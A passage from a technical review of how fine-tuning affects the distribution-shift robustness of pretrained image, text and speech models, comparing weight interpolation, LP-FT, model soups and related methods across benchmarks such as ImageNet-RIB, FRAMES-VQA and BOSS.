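The ratio r plays a similar role to α. At r = 0 the model uses CLIP's original embedding, and larger values give the adapter more influence. Developers usually train with r at 1 and adjust it afterwards, which is difficult without enough labelled images to check the result.

Roschkowski trains several adapters with randomly chosen settings and averages their outputs. Stacking their weight matrices gives one larger adapter that outputs exactly this average, so the method does not need a low-loss path between different sets of weights. He reports that the combined adapter was more accurate and more robust than any of its members, and less sensitive to r. He used between 2 and 16 images per class on eleven datasets but tested robustness on four of the five ImageNet variants, so the result adds evidence about small training sets but not about new kinds of shift.

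### Unseen bird classes

The tests so far used the same classes for fine-tuning and testing. Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026), in *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, also studied classes missing from the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned a large CLIP-type model on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 kinds of birds, and tested it on 348 classes from another dataset, NABirds, that are not in CUB-200. The scores are the percentages of images for which the model ranked the correct class name first.

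| α | CUB-200 | Unseen NABirds classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained) | 88.8 | 82.9 |
| 0.25 | 90.9 | 83.6 |
| 0.5 | 91.5 | 82.3 |
| 0.75 | 91.4 | 78.1 |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 91.1 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning gained 2.2 points on CUB-200 and lost 11.4 on the unseen classes. Interpolating at α = 0.5 recovered 10.7 of the lost points and also slightly improved the CUB-200 score. The score on unseen classes was then 0.7 points below the pretrained model's, and at α = 0.25 it was 0.7 above. Onda and colleagues ran this experiment once, with one model, so differences that small are best read as a tie.

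The recovery was more complete than on Suzuki and colleagues' ten other datasets, where FLYP with interpolation still ended almost 9 points below the zero-shot model. The two bird collections are much more alike than ImageNet and satellite images are, which may have made recovery easier.

Interpolation did beat both the pretrained and the fine-tuned model on one test. Onda and colleagues fine-tuned a second model on captions that listed each bird's features as well as its name. They then tested how well the models matched images of unseen classes to descriptions without names, such as a bird with a yellow belly and a black cap. The pretrained model ranked the right description first for 13.9 per cent of images, the fine-tuned model for 15.1 and the interpolated model for 17.0. Some of what the model learned in fine-tuning carried over to new birds, and interpolation kept it while undoing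 some of the harm from fine-tuning. The scores are low, though, and this too was a single run.

Part of the original loss was avoidable, because Onda and colleagues chose when to stop training by accuracy on CUB-200. In a related run with more structured captions, training from epoch 20 to epoch 60 raised that accuracy from 90.0 to 90.2 and lowered accuracy on unseen classes from 76.1 to 70.8. Stopping earlier would have given interpolation a stronger baseline to beat, though in this run the model would still have been well below the pretrained one.

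### Visual question answering and broken correlations

The clearest failure comes from a task in which the model answers a written question about an image. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's PaliGemma-3B, which generates its answers as text, on about 444,000 questions from VQAv2 and tested it on nine other datasets. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. Ten people had answered each question, and the model's answer earned full marks if at least three of them had given it.

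| | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | LP-FT | WiSE-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 (in-distribution) | 54.4 | 86.3 | 86.0 | 71.4 |
| Rephrased questions | 50.1 | 78.9 | 76.5 | 66.4 |
| VQA-CE (shortcuts fail) | 30.7 | 71.7 | 72.7 | 48.7 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 14.9 | 42.1 | 31.4 | 37.0 |
| VizWiz (users' own, often poor, photos) | 16.8 | 22.9 | 19.0 | 22.4 |
| OK-VQA (outside knowledge) | 28.6 | 48.3 | 43.3 | 42.4 |
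| Average of all nine shifts | 37.2 | 62.6 | 59.3 | 53.5 |

Standard fine-tuning beat both the zero-shot model and WiSE-FT on every shifted dataset. Huang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning did no damage here because PaliGemma kept the structure and loss it had in pretraining, whereas CLIP classifiers usually drop the text encoder and switch to a different loss. They argue that WiSE-FT therefore had no damage to undo, and that mixing in the much weaker zero-shot model only reduced performance.

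This is plausible but incomplete. Fine-tuning also improved greatly on zero-shot CLIP on FMoW and iWildCam, and interpolation still added several points there. The difference lies in how much averaging gained over the midpoint of the two models' scores. On FMoW the interpolated model was 14.6 points above it. In question answering the midpoint under shift is 49.9, so WiSE-FT's 53.5 is only 3.6 points above it, far too little to catch up with the fine-tuned model. (This comparison assumes an even split; an α closer to 1 would probably have cost less.)

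The kind of shift may not be the cause, since WiSE-FT also lost 14.9 points on VQAv2 itself. The experiment also differs from the CLIP experiments in its pretrained model, output and use of LoRA.

Two of the nine datasets are designed to break correlations that models learn in training. VQA-CP changes which answers usually go with each type of question, so that a model can't rely on the most common answer. But every method in the table scored within half a point of its VQAv2 result, so VQA-CP was hardly a shift in this experiment. VQA-CE is a harder test, made up of questions on which shortcuts from the training data give the wrong answer. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on it by 41 points, but WiSE-FT lost 23 of those points. LP-FT scored a point higher than standard fine-tuning, its only gain among the shifts in the table.

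It would be rash to assume this result extends to image classifiers that rely on misleading backgrounds. The usual test is Waterbirds, in which water birds mostly appear over water in training and over land in the hardest test images. Neither Wortsman and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues included it. Interpolation could help there only if the pretrained model relied less on the background than the fine-tuned one did. Developers can check this before averaging the two models.

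Staying close to the pretrained weights did help in question answering when the limit applied during training. Huang and colleagues tested two methods, FTP and SPD, that pull a layer's weights back whenever they move further than a distance γ from their starting point:

θ ← θ₀ + (θ − θ₀) / max(1, ‖θ − θ₀‖/γ)

Each pull is a weight interpolation with α = γ/‖θ − θ₀‖, but training then continues, so the network can adjust. FTP learns a separate γ for each layer. SPD pulls back only the layers whose latest gradient conflicts with the direction they have moved so far.

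SPD had the best score on VQAv2 and the best average across the nine shifts. FTP was less accurate than standard fine-tuning on VQAv2 (81.8 against 86.3) but was the best method on TextVQA, VizWiz and OK-VQA, the three datasets least like the training data. It scored 49.1 on TextVQA, which was 7 points higher than standard fine-tuning and 12 points higher than WiSE-FT.

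## Image models pretrained in other ways

PaliGemma, which interpolation made worse at question answering, differs from CLIP in its pretraining, its output and how Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it. A cleaner comparison keeps image classification as the task and changes only the pretrained model.

Weight interpolation does well in this comparison. It beat ordinary fine-tuning under distribution shift on ALIGN, on BASIC and on a model trained only on labelled images. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) later reported gains of 2 to 7 points over ordinary fine-tuning on all eleven supervised models in its benchmark. LP-FT gained much less. Some CLIP models in the same benchmark lost more than 30 points in fine-tuning, but most of that loss disappeared with a different optimizer and learning rate.

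### ALIGN, BASIC and a model trained on labels

Wortsman and colleagues repeated their 2021 ImageNet experiment on ALIGN and BASIC, two families of image-text models similar to CLIP but trained on other data. They also tried a ViT-H/14 pretrained to classify images from JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images, with no text encoder or contrastive training. The table gives accuracy in per cent with α at 0.5. "Shifts" is the average accuracy on the five ImageNet variants.

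| | ImageNet: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated | Shifts: zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALIGN | 76.4 | 88.2 | 86.3 | 74.6 | 75.0 | 78.4 |
| BASIC-M | 81.4 | 86.2 | 85.6 | 74.5 | 73.2 | 77.3 |
| BASIC-L | 85.6 | 87.5 | 87.9 | 84.1 | 76.3 | 83.4 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 72.9 | 85.4 | 82.9 | 65.3 | 69.8 | 72.1 |

With the even split, BASIC-L has the largest gain over the fine-tuned model under shift, 7.1 points, and it also gains 0.4 points on ImageNet. But it is the only model in the table that ends up below its zero-shot version under shift, by 0.7 points, because fine-tuning had lowered its score by 7.8 points.

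BASIC-L would have done better with a smaller α. At α = 0.2, it matched the fine-tuned model on ImageNet (87.5) and scored 85.0 under shift, 0.9 points above the zero-shot model. The JFT model needed a larger α to stay close to the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. It was 2.5 points below at α = 0.5 but only 0.2 below at α = 0.8, where it still scored 2.2 points above the fine-tuned model under shift.

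The best α on shifted data seems to depend on which of the two models is stronger there. It was between 0.1 and 0.2 for BASIC-L, where the zero-shot model was far ahead; about 0.5 for ALIGN, where the two were nearly level; and between 0.6 and 0.7 for the JFT model, where the fine-tuned version was ahead. This pattern comes from a handful of models, and using it requires some shifted data to compare the two models, but it suggests that 0.5 is a less safe default outside CLIP.

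Fine-tuning raised the JFT model's accuracy on four of the five variants and lowered it by only one point on the fifth, ImageNet-R. Interpolation still added 5.4 points on ImageNet-A and 4.4 on ImageNet-R over the fine-tuned model, so it can help even when fine-tuning does little harm.

### Building a zero-shot classifier by hand

A model trained on labels cannot read captions, so Wortsman and colleagues had to assemble the JFT model's ImageNet classifier themselves.

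1. The pretrained model's final layer has a separate set of weights for each of about 18,000 JFT classes.
2. They looked for a JFT class corresponding to each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and found one for 973.
3. They used the final-layer weights of those JFT classes as the final layer of an ImageNet classifier.
4. No JFT class fitted the other 27. They stopped every version of the model from predicting those classes, including the fine-tuned one, but still counted the images as errors.

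The resulting classifier scored 72.9 per cent on ImageNet without any ImageNet training. The last step makes the comparison along the interpolation path fair, but it also limits every version to a maximum score of about 97.3 per cent. Fine-tuning the model normally, with all 1,000 classes available, would probably give a score slightly above the 85.4 per cent in the table.

This approach depends on pretraining labels that cover the new task. Self-supervised image models, which learn from images without labels or captions, have no class weights to copy. A developer could train a new final layer on the frozen network and interpolate from the result, but that starting point would already depend on the fine-tuning data.

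### Effective robustness during fine-tuning

In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) measured the effective robustness of image classifiers after every epoch of fine-tuning on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. Most of the classifiers were BiT models, a family of large ResNets pretrained on ImageNet, the larger ImageNet-21k or JFT.

During fine-tuning, effective robustness rose, peaked partway through and then declined. The peak was higher for larger networks and for larger, more varied pretraining datasets. Networks trained from random weights never had much effective robustness. By the end of fine-tuning on ImageNet, a JFT-pretrained model had lost all of its effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 but kept some on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

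The model was not becoming less accurate under shift. Accuracy rose on both test sets while effective robustness fell, because accuracy under shift rose more slowly than the trend predicts. For ImageNet-V2, Andreassen and colleagues fitted the trend as

β(x) = expit(0.9225 · logit(x) − 0.4896)

Applied to the JFT-pretrained ViT-H/14 from the 2021 interpolation experiment, their line gives:

| | ImageNet | Expected on V2 | Actual on V2 | Effective robustness |
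|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 72.9 | 60.4 | 66.1 | 5.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 85.4 | 75.8 | 77.6 | 1.8 |
| Interpolated, α = 0.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 75.4 | 3.0 |

These figures are rough because of the 27 excluded classes, but they show the same loss of effective robustness in a different architecture. Interpolation recovered less than a third of it, and the fine-tuned model remained the most accurate on this variant.

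Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep effective robustness at high accuracy, and none worked. The most informative attempt used a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining examples into the fine-tuning data. When a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy fell from 69 to 39 per cent. With replay it fell only to 63 per cent, but the network was no more robust on CIFAR-10.1. Keeping most of the accuracy on the pretraining task was therefore not enough to preserve robustness on the new one, at least for this small network.

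A JFT-pretrained BiT model can be turned into a zero-shot ImageNet classifier by matching JFT classes to ImageNet classes. The resulting classifier was about 5 points less accurate on ImageNet than the best zero-shot CLIP model but had the same effective robustness on ImageNet-V2. So models trained without captions can also have high effective robustness before fine-tuning.

At its peak, the most accurate of the effectively robust models correctly classified 10 per cent of the images that every ordinary ImageNet model in the comparison got wrong. Models that make different mistakes are good candidates for averaging, even if they share no training. When Wortsman and colleagues averaged the outputs of zero-shot CLIP and an independently trained EfficientNet-B6, accuracy under shift rose from the EfficientNet's 62.3 per cent to 75.9 per cent, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 86.5 per cent to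 86.2 per cent. A developer whose image model has no usable zero-shot version can use this method, though it requires running two networks.

### Training the final layer first

LP-FT needs no zero-shot classifier, so it is a natural choice for self-supervised models. Kumar and colleagues introduced it in 2022 with experiments on self-supervised models and CLIP. According to Wortsman and colleagues' summary, they started from the observation that training the whole network often gives higher in-distribution accuracy than training only the final layer, but lower accuracy under shift. LP-FT is designed to get the better result on both.

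The 2021 interpolation experiments allow a check on that observation, since they include both kinds of fine-tuning for several models:

| | Final layer only: ImageNet | Shifts | Whole network: ImageNet | Shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 79.9 | 57.2 | 81.3 | 53.8 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14@336px | 85.2 | 72.6 | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| ALIGN | 85.1 | 73.1 | 88.2 | 75.0 |
| ViT-H/14 (JFT) | 84.0 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 69.8 |

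Both CLIP models fit the pattern. ALIGN and the JFT model do not, because training the whole network was better for them both on ImageNet and under shift. This difference may come from the learning rate rather than the pretraining. Wortsman and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 5·10⁻⁶ for ALIGN and the JFT model, while their default for CLIP was 3·10⁻⁵. CLIP had proved much more robust at lower rates. A learning rate that is too high may therefore cause some of the damage that LP-FT is meant to prevent.

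### ImageNet-RIB step by step

Most experiments fine-tune on ImageNet and test on its variants. Hwang and colleagues fine-tune on the variants themselves. Their benchmark, ImageNet-RIB (Robustness Inheritance Benchmark), uses the five usual variants and three synthetic ones: ImageNet-Cartoon, ImageNet-Drawing and ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other distortions. The procedure is:

1. Measure the pretrained model's accuracy on all eight datasets.
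2. Fine-tune it on one of them.
3. Measure accuracy again on the other seven, and average the seven changes.
4. Start again from the pretrained model with the next dataset, until each of the eight has served once for fine-tuning.
5. Average the eight results.

If A_pre(j) is the pretrained model's accuracy on dataset j, and A_i(j) its accuracy there after fine-tuning on dataset i, the score for dataset i is

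RI_i = (1/7) Σ_{j≠i} [A_i(j) − A_pre(j)]

and the final score, mRI, is the mean of the eight RI_i. A score of zero means that accuracy on the other variants did not change on average. The comparison is with the pretrained model, not the fine-tuned one.

Plain fine-tuning of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet labels gave an mRI of 1.3. This is an average of results that ranged from a loss of 4.0 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A to a gain of 5.9 points after fine-tuning on ImageNet-C. The table gives mRI for this model and three other ViT-B/16 models.

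| | Labels, ImageNet-1K | Labels, ImageNet-21K | CLIP, OpenAI data | CLIP, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 1.3 | −5.5 | −38.0 | −38.1 |
| Final layer only | 0.7 | −0.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| LP-FT | 2.3 | −2.6 | −36.9 | −37.1 |
| Output penalty (LwF) | 3.1 | −1.0 | −33.1 | −33.9 |
| Weight penalty (EWC) | 2.8 | 0.6 | −12.7 | −12.5 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 3.6 | 1.7 | −18.1 | −21.6 |
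| Model soup | 3.9 | 2.2 | −16.0 | −17.9 |

LwF and EWC are proximity penalties from research on continual learning. Unlike L2-SP, EWC penalises changes to each weight according to its estimated importance. The soup is unusual because it averages the pretrained model with the plain, LwF and EWC versions, which makes it partly weight interpolation.

The results on the supervised models agree with the CLIP literature. Averaging weights worked best, and LP-FT improved on plain fine-tuning by 1.0 and 2.9 points. LP-FT probably helped less here than in its original setting because these models already had a trained ImageNet final layer. On a larger supervised model, ViT-L/16, LP-FT scored 1.4 points lower than plain fine-tuning.

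Small differences on the benchmark are hard to interpret because it gives no credit for learning the fine-tuning dataset. Leaving the model unchanged scores zero, which beats every method in the two CLIP columns. The supervised ImageNet-1K model classified 28.0 per cent of ImageNet-Sketch correctly at the start. After fine-tuning on those same sketches, it reached 96.0 per cent with plain fine-tuning, but only 61.4 per cent with WiSE-FT and 50.3 per cent with EWC, which both preserved more of its earlier performance.

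ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch share some images, and all three synthetic datasets are made from the ImageNet validation images. A model fine-tuned on ImageNet-C has therefore been trained on distorted versions of the pictures used to make ImageNet-Cartoon, which may account for part of the 5.9-point gain.

### Why the CLIP models collapsed

The CLIP models' drops are far too large for these reservations to matter. Fine-tuning lowered the LAION-2B model's average on the eight datasets from 61.5 to 23.4 per cent, while the supervised ImageNet-1K model's average rose from 42.7 to 44.0 per cent. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the strongest pretrained model is not necessarily the best one to fine-tune.

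Their main experiment has several unusual conditions. The fine-tuning sets are small, with only 7,500 images in ImageNet-A. All the models in the table, including the CLIP ones, had first been fine-tuned on ImageNet so that they would share its 1,000 classes. Every plain fine-tuning run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with a learning rate of 0.001. SGD is a basic optimizer that changes each weight in proportion to its gradient.

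Neither the round of ImageNet training nor the drawn or distorted style of some of the datasets caused the collapse. When Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models directly, with final layers built from captions, the OpenAI and LAION-2B models still lost 31.2 and 37.4 points. Fine-tuning the ImageNet-tuned OpenAI model on the ImageNet validation photographs also reduced its accuracy on sketches, from 50.9 to 19.7 per cent.

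Interpolation reduced the number of points lost for CLIP's vision transformers but not for its ResNet-50s. OpenAI's ResNet-50 lost 24.1 points with plain fine-tuning and 29.1 with WiSE-FT. The averaged network was worse than either of the two networks averaged, so the low-loss path that interpolation requires did not exist. WiSE-FT did help a supervised ResNet-50 in the same benchmark, which scored 1.2 with it and −5.2 without it.

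The optimizer made the biggest difference. In an ablation, Hwang and colleagues repeated plain fine-tuning using AdamW with a learning rate of 0.00001. AdamW adapts the step size for each weight and is the usual choice for CLIP.

| Plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 | mRI with SGD | mRI with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, ImageNet-1K | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| CLIP, OpenAI data, first tuned on ImageNet | −38.0 | −5.7 |
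| CLIP, LAION-2B, first tuned on ImageNet | −38.1 | −4.8 |
| CLIP, OpenAI data, tuned directly | −31.2 | −0.9 |
| CLIP, LAION-400M, tuned directly | −32.5 | −2.2 |
| CLIP, LAION-2B, tuned directly | −37.4 | −2.6 |

For the ImageNet-tuned LAION-2B model, the new settings recovered 33.3 points, whereas with SGD, interpolation had recovered 16.5 and LP-FT 1.0. The CLIP models still reached at least 99.6 per cent on the fine-tuning data, so the models did not keep their robustness by learning less. The learning rate matters as well as the optimizer. With AdamW at a learning rate of 0.001, the LAION-2B model lost 56.1 points and could not fit the data properly. Lowering the rate with SGD mostly delayed the damage.

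Hwang and colleagues stress that, with AdamW, the CLIP models still lost more accuracy than the supervised ones. This is true, but their stronger claim, that models pretrained on more data end up less accurate under shift, no longer holds. Subtracting 4.8 points from the LAION-2B model's starting average leaves it at 56.7 per cent, compared with 44.4 for the supervised ImageNet-1K model. Among the CLIP models tuned directly, the LAION-2B model is also the most accurate, at 50.9 per cent, with the other two at about 48.

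A small fine-tuning set is not enough to cause a collapse either, at least with interpolation. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned on 16 images per class at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and saw no collapse.

The ablation also provides some evidence about LP-FT's advantage over plain fine-tuning, but it is inconclusive. On the supervised ImageNet-1K model, plain fine-tuning with AdamW scored 1.7, which is 0.6 points below LP-FT with SGD. When both methods used SGD, the gap was 1.0 point. On the LAION-2B model, plain fine-tuning with AdamW scored 32 points higher than LP-FT with SGD. But Hwang and colleagues did not rerun LP-FT or interpolation with AdamW, which might have improved either method too. A fair test would tune the optimizer and learning rate separately for each method.

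### Pretraining data or contrastive objective

CLIP differs from an ordinary ImageNet classifier in both its training data and its training objective. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) separated the effects of the two by training models on the same images in different ways.

For one comparison, "Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training images. It trained one network on the images and this text with CLIP's contrastive loss, and another on the same images with the usual class labels. On most of the shifts, both kinds of model followed the same trend between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift. Neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.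 Starting the caption-trained network from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness.

The other comparison used YFCC-15M, a set of captioned images. Training on it does make CLIP more robust than ImageNet models. Fang and colleagues trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier on the 11 per cent of images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. The classifier scored 35.7 per cent on ImageNet and 18.8 per cent under shift, close to the 37.9 and 19.9 per cent of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

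SimCLR is contrastive, so this result shows that language is not necessary but leaves open whether contrastive training is. Fang and colleagues examined that question separately and found that SimCLRv2 and other self-supervised methods trained on ImageNet had little or no effective robustness. They concluded that CLIP's robustness comes almost entirely from its more varied training images, and that captions matter mainly because they make such images easy to collect.

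The scores in these experiments are low, and Shi and colleagues showed that effective robustness measured against ImageNet tends to favour models trained on other data. This bias weakens the comparison between YFCC and ImageNet much more than the comparison between captions and labels, where both networks saw the same images.

Fang and colleagues studied where robustness comes from, but fine-tuning on a new dataset could still affect the two kinds of model differently. Ramanujan and colleagues (2023) came closer to testing this by varying the pretraining data and measuring robustness after fine-tuning. According to Hwang and colleagues' summary, more pretraining data improved robustness on WILDS, the collection that includes iWildCam and FMoW, while more variety within each class had a limited effect. The apparent conflict with the collapse in ImageNet-RIB largely disappears with AdamW, because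 the model with the most pretraining data then performs best.

ImageNet-RIB also offers some evidence on the pretraining objective. When fine-tuned with SGD, a CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 7.3 points if it was pretrained on LAION-100M, 23.8 if on LAION-400M and 33.0 if on LAION-2B. Contrastive training on captions therefore does not cause a severe collapse unless the dataset is large. It is unclear whether a large dataset would cause one without contrastive training, because the biggest labelled dataset in the benchmark, ImageNet-21K, has only 14 million images. The closest evidence comes from the JFT-pretrained ViT-H/14, which learned from some 300 million images without a contrastive loss. Fine-tuning raised its average accuracy under shift by 4.5 points, but Wortsman and colleagues used AdamW at a low learning rate and the whole ImageNet training set.

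## Text and speech models

Weight interpolation suits CLIP partly because captions give it a working final layer before fine-tuning. Generative language models have a similar advantage because they produce answers as text, use the same output layer before and after fine-tuning, and can usually attempt a new task when prompted. Many text classifiers lack this advantage because the developer adds a new output layer to a language model, and the classifier's predictions are no better than chance before training.

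The results for text and speech are less encouraging than those for images, but they come from far fewer experiments. Text classifiers fine-tuned from the same model can end up in separate regions of weight space, and averaging classifiers from different regions hurts performance. A method related to interpolation raised a small generative model's scores on maths problems in other languages, but it repaired little of the damage in a model fine-tuned with LoRA. In Turkish speech recognition, interpolating towards the original model reduced accuracy on familiar kinds of recording and barely improved it on an unfamiliar kind.

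### The problem with a new output layer

BERT, a language model from 2018, turns a sentence into a vector h. To make it a classifier, a developer adds a matrix V with one row per class and predicts the class with the highest score in Vh. V starts as random numbers. If the rest of the network stays frozen, interpolating between the starting matrix V₀ and the trained matrix V₁ gives the scores

((1 − α)V₀ + αV₁)h = (1 − α)V₀h + αV₁h

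With CLIP's captions, V₀h is already a useful set of scores. In BERT, it is noise.

When fine-tuning has changed the whole network, the developer could keep V₁ and average only the other weights. But V₁ was trained on the fine-tuned network's vectors, and the averaged network produces different ones. The developer could instead interpolate from the model from the first stage of LP-FT, but that model would already depend on the fine-tuning data, as with self-supervised image models.

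Another option is to treat classification as text generation. The developer puts the sentence into a template and trains a generative model to write the name of the class. With the template, the pretrained model can attempt the task even before this training, although it may do so badly.

### Text classification under shift

Most experiments in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used templates of this kind with T5-large, a generative model from Google. The paper introduced BOSS, a benchmark with five tasks: judging sentiment, detecting toxic comments, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, finding names, and answering questions by selecting a passage. Each task has one dataset for fine-tuning and three for testing under shift.

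They built it because many earlier tests of robustness were too easy. Sentiment analysis studies, for example, often paired IMDb with SST, which both consist of film reviews. For their own sentiment task, they fine-tuned T5-large on Amazon product reviews and tested it on seven datasets. They also measured each dataset's similarity to the Amazon reviews by averaging the embeddings of its texts and taking the cosine between that average and the Amazon average.

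| Test set | Kind of text | Similarity to Amazon | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | product reviews | 100 | 90.9 |
| DSC | product reviews | 86.0 | 95.6 |
| DynaSent | sentences written to fool models | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Yelp | business reviews | 49.2 | 89.3 |
| IMDb | film reviews | 36.7 | 92.7 |
| SST | single sentences about films | 33.7 | 75.2 |
| SemEval | tweets | 24.7 | 49.9 |

A dataset's similarity to the Amazon reviews did not reliably predict accuracy. DynaSent is more similar to them than IMDb is, yet accuracy on DynaSent was 45 points lower. Scores on DSC and IMDb are not strictly comparable with the rest, because those two datasets have only positive and negative reviews, while the others also include neutral ones.

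Yuan and colleagues kept DynaSent, SemEval and SST in the BOSS benchmark partly because a fine-tuned T5-large did badly on them. Datasets chosen for one model's failures may be less hard for a different model, so a new model's lead over T5-large on BOSS could partly reflect how the datasets were chosen. ImageNet-A has the same limitation.

They then varied model size, training steps, the amount of training data and the number of trainable weights, and compared accuracy in and out of distribution. On most tasks the two accuracies rose together along a line, as they do for ImageNet and its variants. In question answering, out-of-distribution accuracy rose slowly at first and faster after a turning point. When they fine-tuned on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, and tested on the adversarial collection ANLI, out-of-distribution accuracy first fell and then rose. A single rising trend line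 would therefore give misleading effective-robustness scores for MNLI and ANLI.

Five established robustness methods did not significantly improve on plain fine-tuning on BOSS. This is a reason for caution about text in general, but it is weak evidence about weight interpolation or proximity penalties. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a second benchmark, *GLUE-X*, with 13 shifted test sets, and also described generalization under shift as an open problem for language models.

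On BOSS, Yuan and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with larger language models of the time, such as gpt-3.5-turbo, which had a few worked examples in the prompt and no weight updates. The fine-tuned models were clearly better in distribution when they had enough training data, but the larger models gave the best results under shift. This resembles the trade-off between fine-tuned and zero-shot CLIP. However, the models also differed in size and pretraining, so the comparison doesn't isolate how much fine-tuning itself reduced accuracy under shift.

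### Barriers between fine-tuned classifiers

Model soups do not need a usable zero-shot model, but they do need loss to stay low when interpolating between the fine-tuned models' weights. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that text classifiers often do not meet this condition.

One study compared BERT classifiers that differed only in random seed, which set the starting values of the new output layer and the order of the training data. Its tasks included MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Classifiers with similar MNLI accuracy can rely on quite different rules. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences share the same words, which would wrongly accept "the lawyer thanked the doctor" as following from "the doctor thanked the lawyer". The diagnostic test HANS contains many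 such pairs.

Juneja and colleagues took the five models that did best on these pairs and the five that did worst, and interpolated between them two at a time. The good models connected well to each other, and so did the bad ones. Between a good model and a bad one, the loss on ordinary MNLI data rose. A standard measure of such a barrier is its height above the straight line between the two losses:

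BH(θ_A, θ_B) = max over α of [ L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B) ]

The barrier height can miss a bump in the middle of a dip. Suppose both models have a loss of 0.5, and along the path the loss drops to 0.3, climbs to 0.45 and drops to 0.3 again before returning to 0.5. The loss never exceeds 0.5, so the barrier height is zero, but a barrier of 0.15 separates the two low points. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier height on any stretch of the path.

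Grouping the MNLI models by this gap produced two clusters, neither of which had simply learned the intended rule. Models in the smaller cluster mostly treated sentences as unordered sets of words. Models in the larger cluster were sensitive to grammar but tended towards a different shortcut, accepting any complete clause of the first sentence as true. Such a model might conclude "the bank fails" from "if the bank fails, the town suffers".

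Models fine-tuned on QQP, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing, formed similar clusters, and a model's cluster strongly predicted its accuracy on pairs with rearranged words. More training rarely made a model switch clusters. Models near the edge of the shortcut cluster sometimes drifted out of it, while those near its centre moved further in. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, outlying models were extremely rare.

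These experiments are a small, concrete example of the concern behind goal misgeneralization, because the training data fit more than one rule and the random seed determined which one the model learned. The convexity gap can sort models into groups using only in-distribution data, but a test like HANS is still needed to identify which group learned the better rule. The clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so behaviour under shift was not the only difference between them.

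Juneja and colleagues' result is a reason to check for loss barriers between text classifiers before averaging their weights. They suggest that such barriers may explain why Wortsman and colleagues, in their 2022 work on model soups, found averaging less effective on text than on images. But barriers between two fine-tuned models don't show that a barrier separates either one from the pretrained model, so the result bears more directly on soups, which average fine-tuned models, than on weight interpolation, which averages a fine-tuned model with the pretrained one.

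Barriers also occur between image models. In *Model soups need only one ingredient*, Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026) used Model Stock to combine each of the 2,415 possible pairs of 70 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Model Stock averages two fine-tuned models and then moves the average part of the way back towards the starting weights. The two models in one pair scored 76.2 and 76.5 per cent on ImageNet, and the model they started from scored 75.4, but their combination scored 13.2. At least two other pairs also ended below 50 per cent. Such collapses were rare, but starting from the same pretrained CLIP model did not prevent them.

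### Old skills and new tasks

With generative models, it is easy to confuse keeping old skills, such as answering history questions after fine-tuning on maths, with doing the new task under shift, such as solving maths problems in a language absent from the fine-tuning data. A developer who wants a maths tutor for German schools needs a model that can solve maths problems in German, and a good history score is weak evidence that it can.

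Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested both on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model from Alibaba, although they call both "out-of-distribution" performance. Their method, MonoSoup, is a more selective version of weight interpolation. For each layer, it takes the change that fine-tuning made to the weights, ΔW = W₁ − W₀, and splits it into independent directions with a singular value decomposition. Each direction has a size σᵢ, with the largest first. The method then works as follows:

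1. It computes an effective number of large directions, k = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) rounded to a whole number, where pᵢ is σᵢ divided by the sum of all the sizes.
2. It puts the k largest directions into ΔW_high and the rest into ΔW_low.
3. It sets λ_low = ρ + (1 − ρ)c and λ_high = 1 − λ_low. Here ρ = (σₖ₊₁/σ₁)² measures how slowly the sizes fall off, and c = ‖ΔW_low‖/‖ΔW‖ is the relative size of the low part.
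4. The new weights are W₀ + λ_high ΔW_high + λ_low ΔW_low.

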